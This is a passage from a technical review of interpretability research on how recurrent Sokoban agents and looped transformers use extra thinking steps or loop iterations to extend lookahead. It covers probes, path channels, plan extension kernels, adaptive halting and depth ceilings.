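|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start of the cycle, or at the matched step | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step, in percentage points | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that pacing is associated with an unfinished plan. The other two rows are weaker evidence because the pairs matched in time but not in plan quality. A plan that starts at 51 percent has more room to improve than one at 68 percent, and it might have improved quickly without pacing.

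Experiments that supplied the computation in another way address this better. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 percent of the cycles in the first five steps. The researchers also stopped the agent just before it began a cycle and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the cycle, and did so for at least 30 steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the work, reported that 82 percent of cycles disappeared under this kind of replacement. This doesn't conflict with the 60 percent figure, which measures matching paths rather than missing cycles.

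The original agent could not stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions with a do-nothing move. Its penalty was between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for an ordinary move stayed at 0.1. The agents used the do-nothing move more often when its penalty was smaller. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including do-nothing moves, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Standing still had therefore replaced some of the walking, as expected if the walking served mainly to pass time. If the agents had used the do-nothing move only because of its low penalty, the total should have risen.

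The researchers caution that some cycles are accidental. The improvements inside and outside cycles overlap considerably, and some cycles remained when the agent had thinking steps or a way to wait with a smaller penalty. In a handmade level with two equally good routes, the agent walked three steps to the right, came back and went left, which looks more like a change of plan than a pause. The agent also circles until time runs out once a level has become unsolvable, so the retraining analysis excluded cycles after the last box placement. The network doesn't seem to represent whether it is pacing, since a probe for this scored an F1 of only 31 percent, against 13 percent for always guessing yes.

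Pacing can hide the effect of thinking steps. An agent that would have paced for six steps may gain little from six thinking steps, because they replace computation it would have had anyway. Researchers who compare budgets should therefore count the ticks up to the first push, or whichever decision they are testing, and record any cycles before it.

### Adaptive halting

Some networks have an explicit rule that sets how much computation they use. A looped model may have a halting head, a small extra layer that estimates after each iteration whether to stop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) lists other signals, such as the model's confidence, the entropy of its predictions (how widely it spreads probability over the options) and whether the predictions have stopped changing. The Looped Actor, a Sokoban agent, uses the last of these signals.

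Adaptive halting can save a great deal of computation when hard cases are rare. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of one-decision tasks in which an adaptive policy always chooses correctly and averages at most cn + 1 computing steps, where n sets the size of the input and c is a constant. Any equally accurate policy that has a program of limited length and takes the same time on every input needs more than n² steps once n is large enough. The adaptive policy's average is low because most inputs are easy, but it still uses far more steps on the hard ones. Reporting its success on hard inputs alongside its average number of steps would therefore understate the computation it used on those inputs.

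The reported average number of iterations may differ from the average number the model ran. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the halting head assigns a probability to stopping after each of eight iterations. The expected number of iterations under these probabilities is 3.7, but the model stops only when their running total reaches 90 percent. The total is 82 percent after seven iterations, so the model runs all eight.

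The log should therefore record the number of iterations executed for each decision, along with the halting rule, its threshold and the maximum number of iterations allowed. It should also mark the decisions where the model stopped only because it had reached the maximum. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* distinguishes failures where the model never computed a good answer from failures where it computed one but stopped at the wrong iteration. Researchers can tell these apart if they save the output after every iteration.

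To measure how lookahead depth changes with computation, researchers have to switch off the halting rule and run the same positions at several forced budgets. A complete log of the budgets a model chooses for itself is not enough, because the model may run longer on positions that need longer plans. Rusch and colleagues found that, in the levels it solved, their agent ran more loops when more pushes remained. In such data, depth would appear to rise with computation even if the extra loops had no effect.

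## What Sokoban agents gain from more thinking steps

Three teams gave trained DRC agents extra thinking steps at the start of a level, and in all three cases the agents solved more levels. The gain is modest, at about 5 percent on medium Boxoban levels, and adding too many steps can make an agent worse. A higher solve rate alone doesn't show that an agent looks further ahead. Only one experiment, which used corridors of different lengths, comes close to measuring how lookahead depth changes with thinking time.

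### Solve rates

Guez and colleagues found the 5 percent gain in five networks that had finished training on unfiltered levels. They ran each network on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps.

They gave the same treatment to a plain LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is a flat list of numbers instead of a grid that matches the board. It did not improve, so having a memory is not enough for an agent to benefit from waiting. The grid may not be what makes the difference, though, because plain LSTMs were also much weaker players. A plain LSTM larger than the one in this test solved 74 percent of unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent.

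Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own DRC(3,3), which they had trained for two billion steps. Without thinking steps, the agent solved about 77 percent of medium validation levels. Six thinking steps raised this success rate by 4.7 percent. If the 4.7 is in percentage points, the agent used the extra steps to solve about one in five of the levels it would otherwise have failed.

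Bush and colleagues trained a third agent, also a DRC(3,3), for 250 million steps, giving it the board as a grid of symbols instead of an image. They tested it with zero to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and it solved more levels of both kinds when it had time to think. This agent could choose to stand still, and its penalty per step was only 0.01 points, a tenth of the penalty for the agent of Taufeeque and colleagues. On some levels it still moved too early, even though waiting would have lost it very few points.

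These gains are small compared with what a conventional search can achieve with more time. A DRC(9,1) that Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels solved 80 percent of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. A tree search guided by the smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94 percent, but took ten hours.

### How the gain changes during training

The benefit of thinking steps depends on how long the agent has trained. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the agent's success with eight thinking steps and with none at many points in training. Most of the gap appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and it grew slightly until 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

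Without thinking steps, the agent's success rate on medium levels rose from 48 percent after 100 million training steps to 77 percent after two billion. The researchers speculate that the network learned better rules for when to think on these levels, so forced thinking steps would add less. A shrinking gain from thinking steps may therefore mean that an agent manages its time better, not that it plans less.

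Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they counted how many extra medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps, and measured how well probes could read its plan. The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read a reasonably accurate plan. We would expect this if thinking steps work by improving the plan, but it is weak evidence on its own because many abilities improve together early in training.

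### When more thinking stops helping

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent did slightly worse on medium levels with more than 16 thinking steps (48 extra ticks). A change in the solve rate is a net figure, so it can hide levels that the agent solves only with less time. The researchers found a level that the agent solved with zero to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. In another level, six thinking steps led the agent to start with a different box and then backtrack, so it finished later than it would have without them.

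A result from Bush and colleagues may help explain the drop. They gave their agent levels with boxes and targets but no player. The agent still formed plans, but in some of these levels the plan disappeared after many steps and nothing replaced it. If plans also disappear on ordinary levels, waiting many steps could undo some of the benefit gained from the first few. No one has tested this on the levels where performance drops.

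Taufeeque and colleagues also tried up to 128 thinking steps on 23 collections of levels made for human players, many larger than 10 by 10. The agent's normal readout works for only one board size, so they replaced it with probes that predict the next move at every square and combined the predictions. In 11 of the 23 collections, the agent solved more levels with some number of thinking steps than with none. In six of those 11, it did best with only two or four steps. The improvements were usually a few levels per collection, and picking the best of eight step counts for each collection makes them look larger than they are.

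Much longer waits occasionally helped. The agent needed 32 thinking steps to solve one large level and 128 to solve another. But on zigzag levels, where the agent has to push boxes along a winding route, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. In the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the whole route. The replacement readout may have contributed to these failures, since it was only about 78 percent accurate on medium levels.

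### Reading the plan while the agent waits

The two teams that used probes also looked at what happens inside the agent during the thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues used their box-movement probe and found that the plan's length and F1 score both rose over the thinking steps, and also across the three ticks within a single step.

Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and read its plan after each of the 15 ticks. Their probes for box movements and for the agent's own movements became more accurate over these ticks in all three layers. The plan therefore improves throughout the wait, even when the agent cannot act.

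The F1 score compares the plan with what the agent later does, so it rises whenever the agent settles on a course of action, even a bad one. The higher solve rates suggest that the agent tends to settle on something better.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their probe without the first five steps of each episode, so some of the rise in its accuracy could come from the network's activations becoming more like those in its training data. This is less of a concern for Bush and colleagues, who trained their probes on whole episodes, although they used only the activations after each step's last tick.

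### DRC agents of other sizes

Agents that add the same number of serial layers per thinking step differ noticeably in how much they gain from extra steps, so serial computation can't be all that matters. Bush and colleagues trained two more agents, one with nine layers and one tick per step, and the other with one layer and nine ticks. The table compares them with the DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues.

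| Agent | Training steps | Thinking steps given | Serial layers added | Gain on medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2 billion | 6 | 54 | 4.7% |
| DRC(9,1) | 100 million | 5 | 45 | 5.3% |
| DRC(1,9) | 100 million | 5 | 45 | 0.8% |

The last gain is small enough to be due to chance. It would be only eight levels out of 1,000, the number Bush and colleagues used to test their main agent. The DRC(1,9) was also the weaker player, solving 85 percent of unseen levels compared with 94 percent for the DRC(9,1). Even so, its plan became more accurate over 45 ticks of thinking. A plan can therefore improve, as measured by the probe, with almost no effect on how many levels the agent solves.

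One possible reason for the difference is how much of its plan each agent has formed before its first move. By then, the DRC(1,9) has updated its plan nine times and the DRC(9,1) only once. Bush and colleagues noticed that the DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to arrive at a plan than their other agents, so it may have had more planning left to do.

The DRC(1,1) trained by Taufeeque and colleagues fits this explanation. It has one layer and one tick, so each thinking step adds only one serial layer, but it benefited from thinking steps about as much as their DRC(3,3). Its plan also grew longer and more accurate during those steps.

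However, the DRC(1,1) seems to look less far ahead. Its probe predicted nearby box movements well but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe on distant ones. The DRC(1,1) probe had an overall F1 score of 72.3, compared with 86.4 for the DRC(3,3) probe, but the researchers tested the two on levels of different difficulty. The same paper also gives the scores as about 60 and 84, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison does suggest that two agents can gain similar amounts from extra time and still differ in how far ahead they plan.

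### Feedforward networks

The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained can't use thinking steps, but it still represents a plan. A probe that read all its layers predicted box movements with an F1 score of 84.5, nearly as high as for the DRC(3,3). As expected, the plan was no more accurate later in an episode, because the network rebuilds it from the board at every step.

The ResNet's score is another reason not to treat F1 as a measure of good planning. The network solved 59 percent of medium levels, far fewer than the DRC(3,3), even though a probe could predict its behaviour almost as well as the DRC(3,3)'s. The researchers concluded that the ResNet also represents long plans, but that more of them are wrong.

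Its plan does develop within a single pass. When the researchers probed each layer separately, the F1 score rose from the early layers to the middle ones, reaching 63.9. The score was much higher when they probed all the layers together, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan. Bush and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box movement improved until about the tenth block, and their probes for agent movement until about the sixteenth. The network may plan the boxes' movements first and then the agent's.

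Both networks therefore show a plan improving with serial computation, but only until they run out of layers.

### The Looped Actor

Rusch and colleagues built the Looped Actor, an agent that reuses its weights to keep computing, as DRC agents do, but carries nothing over from one move to the next, like a ResNet. At every move, it passes a description of the board through the same transformer block repeatedly, mixing the original description back in after each loop. They designed it to reach a fixed point, a state that another loop would leave unchanged.

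The agent stops looping when its choice of move has settled. After loop ℓ, it has a probability p_ℓ(a) for each possible move a. It halts at the first loop where

D_KL(p_(ℓ−1) ‖ p_ℓ) = Σ_a p_(ℓ−1)(a) · ln[p_(ℓ−1)(a) / p_ℓ(a)] < τ.

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities changed in the last loop, and τ is a threshold the researchers choose. If there are only two moves, a loop that raises the probability of the first from 60 to 90 percent gives a divergence of about 0.31, and one that raises it from 90 to 91 percent gives about 0.0006.

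This rule depends only on the current move. If the first push is obvious, the agent may stop before it has worked out the rest of the solution, and it can return to the problem at its next move. The number of loops is therefore a poor measure of how complete the plan is.

With a limit of 16 loops, the adaptive Looped Actor solved about twice as many unfiltered Boxoban levels as a transformer with 16 separate blocks and 16 times as many parameters. A model that ran the block only once learned almost nothing. Versions that always ran 4 or 8 loops did substantially worse than the adaptive agent. A version that always ran 16 loops matched it, but the adaptive agent was over 60 percent faster because it usually stopped early.

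These versions have different weights, so their results don't form a depth curve. The same caution applies to a theoretical result that Rusch and colleagues cite. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some tasks, policies with more computation can succeed and generalise to longer horizons where policies with less computation fail.

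To see how the plan develops within one network, Rusch and colleagues computed the shortest solution to each of 50,000 levels that the agent had not trained on. They trained probes to predict a particular future push in that solution, such as the fourth, from the agent's internal state after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 loops. Each probe chose among 16 combinations of box and direction, so random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

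| Push to predict | Probe on the encoded board, no loops | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | – | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 16% | 27% | 30% |

Looping helped most with the nearest pushes. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for the next push, 15 for the fourth and only 3 for the sixteenth. The agent already roughly represented the distant pushes after a single loop, and further loops barely improved this. The researchers conclude that the agent uses its loops mainly to refine nearby decisions.

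Whether this counts as deeper lookahead depends on the threshold. If a push has to be predictable 40 percent of the time, the fourth push fails after one loop and passes after 16, so depth has grown. If the threshold is 25 percent, all three pushes in the table already pass after one loop, so the table shows no growth in depth.

The Looped Actor may plan as far ahead as a DRC agent despite its low scores for distant pushes. Its probe has to predict which push comes sixteenth, so it can get the order wrong even when it has the right route for every box. The DRC probes ignore the order. They also predict what the agent will do, rather than what it should do as the Looped Actor's probes do.

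Rusch and colleagues also counted loops in ordinary play. In levels the agent solved, the average rose from about 6 loops with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining, or roughly one extra loop for every four or five pushes. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the number of pushes. In those levels, the agent may have settled on a move without finding a solution.

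### The depth curve so far

The corridor levels of Bush and colleagues come closest to giving a depth curve, because they vary thinking time and required lookahead separately while the weights stay fixed. With no thinking steps, the agent solved at least half the levels with corridors of length 2. It needed one thinking step to do the same at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14. (The paper's text gives the second length as 4, but the set contains no corridors of that length.)

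| Thinking steps | Ticks before the first move | Serial layers before the first move | Longest corridor with at least half the levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 14 |

If K is the number of thinking steps, these points lie on the line

corridor length = 2 + 4K, for K from 0 to 3.

Each thinking step extended the agent's solved depth by about four squares. This estimate is imprecise because the researchers tested only every fourth length. The agent's limit could be from 2 to 5 squares with no thinking steps, and from 10 to 13 with two. The true rate could therefore be between 2.5 and 5.5 squares per thinking step.

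The curve also has no visible ceiling, since 14 was the longest corridor in the set. The agent might have handled longer ones with four or five thinking steps. Results on the zigzag levels suggest that a ceiling exists, but they come from a different agent with a modified readout, so they can't be added to the same curve.

All four points come from one agent. Bush and colleagues did not report corridor results for their DRC(9,1) or DRC(1,9), and Taufeeque and colleagues did not run a comparable test on the agent they trained for eight times as long. A DRC(1,1) would be especially useful to test because it acts after every tick, which would let researchers measure its solved depth one tick at a time instead of three.

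The other measures of depth have larger gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues' 50-step figure combines different amounts of computation, so plotting depth against thinking time would require repeating the measurement after zero, one, two and more thinking steps. Neither team tested whether editing a distant part of the plan affects the current move more after more thinking steps.

The probe results for the Looped Actor cover several loop counts on fixed weights, but there are no matching solve rates. Researchers could measure these by forcing the trained agent to act after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 loops on levels whose required lookahead is known. Running it for more than 16 loops would also show whether it can use more computation than it had in training.

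## How a plan grows from tick to tick, and where growth stops

On the corridor levels, each thinking step extended the solved depth of a DRC(3,3) by about four squares. In the 2026 conference version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced such growth to particular weights in their own DRC(3,3). A plan starts as short fragments next to the boxes and targets, and each pass through a layer can lengthen a fragment by one square. The weights also limit how long a fragment can get, and extra thinking time doesn't seem to raise this limit.

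### Path channels

The hidden state of DRC(3,3) has 96 channels (maps of the board), 32 in each layer. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found that 59 carry parts of the plan. They call these path channels.

The simplest path channels each represent one direction. If a "box down" channel is highly active at a square, the agent is going to push a box down from that square. A route of two pushes down and two to the right therefore appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. (Some channels use negative numbers for this, but the description below treats them all as positive.)

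| Group | Number of channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement (path) | 20 | The direction of a future push |
| Agent movement (path) | 10 | The direction of a future step by the agent |
| Combined (path) | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

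A single map can't hold two different pushes from the same square, which is a problem when two boxes have to cross a square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels for later moves. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

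Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 percent. The network could rebuild part of its plan within each step, which may be why it still solved some levels.

The channels also reflect the agent's future moves, not just the layout of the board. A linear regression on the current positions of objects and the agent's future moves predicted the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 66 percent, compared with 21 percent for current positions alone.

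Most of this analysis concerns one network, but four others trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension kernels.

### How a fragment starts and grows

The encoder, which processes the image of the board before the recurrent layers, starts the fragments by activating a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. Together with a layer's own filter, the encoder covers a window of nine by nine squares.

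The recurrent layers then extend these fragments. Each layer computes four sets of values, called gates, and combines them into its new hidden state. Every gate has the form

gate = squash(W_e ∗ e + W_1 ∗ h_below + W_2 ∗ h_own + b).

Here e is the encoded board, h_below is the output of the layer below, h_own is the layer's own output from the previous tick, and b is a constant. For the first layer, h_below is the last layer's output from the previous tick. The symbol ∗ means sliding a three-by-three filter over the board, and "squash" keeps the result within a fixed range.

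Some filters in W_1 and W_2, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, copy activation from a square to its neighbour. In a "right" channel, a forward kernel activates the square to the right of an active one, so a route grows away from its box. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, so a route grows back from its target. These kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so the network has learned part of the game's rules.

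Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route bend. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so the network tends to extend a route straight until something blocks it. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues describe routes that first grow in straight lines and then add turns near walls.

The kernels alone would extend a route past its target or into a wall. The encoder and the object channels prevent this by adding negative values at those squares. The encoder also cancels each part of the route once the agent has completed it, because it detects the new positions of the agent and the boxes.

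The box's route still has to determine the agent's next move. The agent-movement channels copy the route and add the agent's walk to the box. The copy is shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Other channels pick out the next move at the agent's square and spread it across the board for the readout network. A distant push can therefore appear in the plan before it affects the agent's choice.

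### Two equal routes in a small level

One small level shows how these parts work together. The target lies below and to the right of the box, and two routes are equally good: down then right, or right then down. The agent acts after every third tick.

By the second tick, the encoder had started both routes, and the "down" and "right" channels were about equally active on the box's square. Over the next six ticks, the straight kernels lengthened the fragments and the turn kernels extended them around the corners. By the sixth tick, "down" had suppressed "right" on the box's square, which settled the push direction in time for the agent's second move but not its first.

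The suppression comes from kernels that connect the short-term channels. At each square, a direction's activation strengthens itself and weakens the other directions, so a small lead grows quickly. In this level, "down" won because it strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This competition doesn't involve the long-term channels, so the network can keep a later route that conflicts with an immediate one.

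Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether length affects which route wins by writing two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and one seven. When both were two squares short of the target, the network selected the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer one was three squares short, the network selected the shorter one. The network usually selects short routes because they reach the target sooner. Once one route has won, the others disappear, so extra ticks may help the network more with finding a route that works than with finding the shortest one.

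### Backing out of a dead end

The network can also abandon a route that turns out to be blocked. In the clearest example, a level of 20 by 20 squares, routes were growing from both the box and the target by the fourth tick. The route from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight, met a wall, turned, and had run into another wall by the 17th tick.

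The second wall had strong negative activation, and the extension kernels passed this back along the route just as they pass on positive activation. This weakened the route all the way back to the junction, so the other branch could grow. By the 29th tick, that branch had joined the route from the box. Correcting the mistake took about 12 ticks, the equivalent of four environment steps.

When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the planned route went straight through it. They then tried the same edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square was negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. The competition between directions also produces negative values in short-term channels, which probably explains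 part of the lower figure.

### How fast a plan can grow

A three-by-three filter combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so an extension kernel can lengthen a fragment by at most one square per layer. DRC(3,3) runs nine layers in series in each environment step, which gives a limit of nine squares per step. With K thinking steps, a DRC(D,N) agent can lengthen a fragment before its first move by at most

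D × N × (K + 1) squares.

For DRC(3,3), this is nine squares without thinking steps and 63 with six. For DRC(1,1), it is one square and seven.

A fragment has to pass from layer to layer to reach this limit. Each layer receives its own output only from the previous tick, so a fragment that stayed in one layer would grow by three squares per environment step. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the network has several channels for the same direction. The third layer has no channel devoted to downward box pushes, so downward routes may grow more slowly unless the combined channels compensate.

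Growth from both ends closes a gap twice as fast. If the box and the target are separated by a gap of G squares, the minimum number of environment steps is

G/9 from one end, or G/18 from both ends.

A gap of 36 squares would take four steps from one end and two from both.

The limit applies only to the extension kernels, and information can also travel in two other ways. The encoder's window extends about four squares in each direction, so every fragment starts with information about nearby squares. The pooled summary of each layer's previous output reaches the whole board at once, but it is the same at every square. It can indicate that a channel is active somewhere but not where, so it can't trace a route by itself.

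The limit also applies to the length of a route rather than the distance across the board. On a 10 by 10 board, any two squares are at most nine squares apart, counting a diagonal move as one, so information can reach any square within one environment step. A route that winds around walls can be much longer than nine squares, and the network has to trace it square by square.

Measured growth is slower than the limit. In the 20 by 20 level, activations had spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target after four ticks, when the limit was 12 squares plus the encoder's head start. (The paper's text gives the time as four steps, but the picture it refers to comes from the fourth tick.) On the corridor levels, growth was about four squares per thinking step, less than half the limit. In ordinary play, the plan grew by about two squares per step even while the agent was pacing, although this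 is net growth, after subtracting completed and abandoned pushes.

The difference likely arises because the network spends ticks on dead ends, the turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones, and a newly activated square may need more than one tick to become active enough to pass its signal on.

If planning speed matters, a slower agent should gain less from the same number of thinking steps on levels that need long routes. On medium levels, DRC(1,1), the slower agent, gained about as much as DRC(3,3) from six thinking steps. On hard levels, DRC(1,1) gained 2.0 percentage points and DRC(3,3) gained 6.9. This fits a speed limit if hard levels need longer routes, but DRC(1,1) is also a weaker network in other ways, which could explain the difference.

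### The zig-zag ceiling

No number of thinking steps got Taufeeque and colleagues' agent past 15 by 15 on the zig-zag levels, so speed isn't the only constraint. If it were, the agent could plan a route of any length by waiting long enough.

In the later study, the agent failed 30 by 30 and 40 by 40 versions of the 20 by 20 level with the dead end. In the 40 by 40 version, the activations grew weaker as the route got longer, and the plan did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the network having trained only on 10 by 10 levels, so that its kernels became only strong enough for boxes and targets that were fairly close together.

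They tested this by multiplying the recurrent weights W_1 and W_2 by 1.2, without retraining. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the other level up to 40 by 40. It ran the same number of layers per step as before, so a shortage of steps alone can't explain the original failures. The result also makes it less likely that the replacement readout, which the agent needs on large boards, caused the failure at 16 by 16.

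A simple calculation shows why a fading signal would produce a ceiling that waiting can't raise. Suppose that each square passes on a fraction g of its activation to the next. If a_0 is the activation at the start of the route, the activation after k squares is

a_k = g^k × a_0.

More ticks don't change this value, because each square gets its activation from a neighbour that is already weak. The last two columns of the table are based on invented values of g and the assumption that the network can't use a signal below 2 percent of its starting strength.

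| Recurrent weights multiplied by | What the agent did | Invented g | Squares reached in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved zig-zags up to 15 by 15; plan faded after 10 to 15 squares in the 40 by 40 level | 0.75 | 13 |
| 1.2 | Solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25 and the 40 by 40 level | 0.90 | 37 |
| 1.4 | Plan got stuck in a loop in the 40 by 40 level | 1.05 | No limit |

When g is above 1, activation grows along a route, so a wrong route may sustain itself. The real network behaved similarly with a factor of 1.4. It could not abandon the wrong path, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. (The paper's main text reports that the network solved the 40 by 40 level with a factor of 1.4, but the appendix reports that it did so with 1.2 and shows the failure at 1.4.) Increasing the factor can therefore raise the ceiling only so far before the network loses its ability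 to correct mistakes.

The evidence for fading is good but incomplete. Stronger weights may also speed up growth, if each square needs fewer ticks to become active. Researchers could separate the two effects by plotting a fragment's length after every tick, with the original and the scaled weights. If only fading matters, both curves should rise at the same rate at first, and the curve for the scaled weights should level off later. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all of W_1 and W_2, so the strength of the path signal probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

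A limit of 10 to 15 squares is consistent with the finding that a probe can predict box moves 50 steps ahead, because the limit applies to one continuous stretch of a route. Fifty environment steps can include several short routes for different boxes, each with its own starting points, and the walks between them.

### A simple model of rate and ceiling

These results suggest a rough model of how lookahead depth depends on thinking time. Depth rises at a steady rate until it reaches a ceiling set by the weights:

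L(K) = min(L_0 + r × K, C).

A simple illustration of lookahead depth after K thinking steps is L(K) = min(L_0 + rK, C), where L_0 is the depth without any thinking steps, r is the gain per step, and C is the ceiling. Nobody has fitted this formula to a full depth curve. For the agent of Bush and colleagues, the corridor levels give L_0 = 2 and r = 4, but they show only that C is at least 14. If C were 30, the agent would reach it after (30 − 2)/4 = 7 thinking steps, and further steps would add nothing.

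In this model, an agent may fail a problem either because it needs more time or because its lookahead depth has reached a ceiling that it would need different weights to raise. To tell which applies, researchers have to test time budgets on both sides of the point where growth stops. Depth grows steadily before that point and stays flat after it, so an experiment that covers only one side will miss the change.

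The model fails in several ways. Depth need not rise smoothly, because a route that grows from both ends may become useful only when the two parts meet. Depth can also fall temporarily when the network abandons a dead end. Finally, the formula cannot represent harm from too much thinking, even though success on medium levels drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

The rate and the ceiling also depend on the level. With its original weights, the agent solved the 20 by 20 level with the dead end but failed the 16 by 16 zig-zag, so board size alone doesn't determine where it fails. Turns may be part of the reason, since the turn kernels are weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that moving the agent's starting position by one square sometimes changed which plan it chose, for no reason they could identify.

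The agent doesn't have to plan a whole route before it moves. The full route through a 15 by 15 zig-zag is probably much longer than 15 squares, so the agent may solve such levels by extending its plan as it pushes the box. The largest zig-zag it can solve is therefore evidence that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't give the value of C. Measuring C would require longer versions of the corridor levels, where the agent has to work out the whole corridor before its first push.

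## Lookahead per iteration in looped transformers

A DRC(3,3) agent can lengthen a fragment of its plan by at most one square per layer. The comparable figure for a looped transformer is the number of problem steps it resolves per loop iteration, which ranges from about one to several depending on its training. Extra iterations at test time can let a trained model solve longer problems than it saw in training, but on most tasks only up to about one and a half times the length of the longest training problem.

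Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which the model follows a chain where each step has only one possible continuation. These tasks measure how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it answers. Lookahead requires that ability, but it usually also requires comparing alternatives, which these tasks don't test.

### Following arrows around a circle

In the circle task of Sesodia and colleagues, a small transformer receives the 16 arrows in random order, a starting point s and a number of hops H, from 1 to 15. It has to name the point it reaches after H hops from s. If π(s) is the point the arrow from s leads to, the answer is π^H(s), or π applied H times to s. The researchers knew every intermediate point but never gave the model these points as labels during training.

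A model's solved-chain depth, H*, is the largest number of hops up to which its accuracy stays at or above 80 percent. A model that scores 95, 90, 70 and 85 percent on one to four hops has an H* of 2, because it fails at three. A model solves the task if its H* is 15. An H* of 15 proves only that the model can take eight steps in sequence, because it can reach the end of a long walk by a shorter route backwards.

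The researchers compared a four-layer block looped eight times with an untied transformer, whose 32 layers each have their own weights. They trained each model five times from different random starting points.

| Learning rate | Looped model, runs that solved the task | Untied model, runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

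The untied model can therefore represent a solution, but it learns one over a narrower range of learning rates. Both models run 32 serial layers, so the number of layers doesn't explain the difference. A 16-layer block looped twice also runs 32 layers, and it never solved the task at the highest learning rate.

On a circle of 32 points, where going forwards is the shorter route for up to 15 hops, the looped model did much worse. Its H* was 6, 0 and 1 in three runs, and the untied model's was 1 in all three. The looped model's advantage on longer chains therefore comes from a single run.

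### The staircase

Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations after every layer to find the intermediate points of the walk. In the looped model, the points became readable one after another through the layers. The untied model that had learned the task at the lower rate did not show this pattern. On four-hop questions, none of its points beyond the start were readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four became readable between layers 26 and 30.

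The researchers also probed looped models with other block sizes. The table shows how they handled eight-hop questions.

| Layers in block | Loops available | Loops needed for eight hops | Serial layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | up to 12 | up to 24 |
| 4 | 8 | up to 8 | up to 32 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that a model takes about one hop per loop when it has enough loops, and several per loop when it has too few. But the pace is uneven within a walk: the four-layer model took about two loops to make its first hop and later made two hops in one loop. One run of the two-layer model answered 99 percent of eight-hop questions correctly even though the probes never detected hops 2 to 7.

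All three models run 32 serial layers, so those with fewer loops have larger blocks. Part of the difference in hops per loop may therefore be due to block size. The models differ much less in layers per hop, with each using roughly three to four.

But the rate also seems to depend on the number of loops in training. A four-layer block looped four times solved the task in two of five runs. Some questions require eight sequential hops, so the block must have averaged two hops per loop on those, about twice the rate of the same-sized block with eight loops. Sesodia and colleagues report that *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) found a similar effect on a different task, where the training budget set how many positions each loop resolved.

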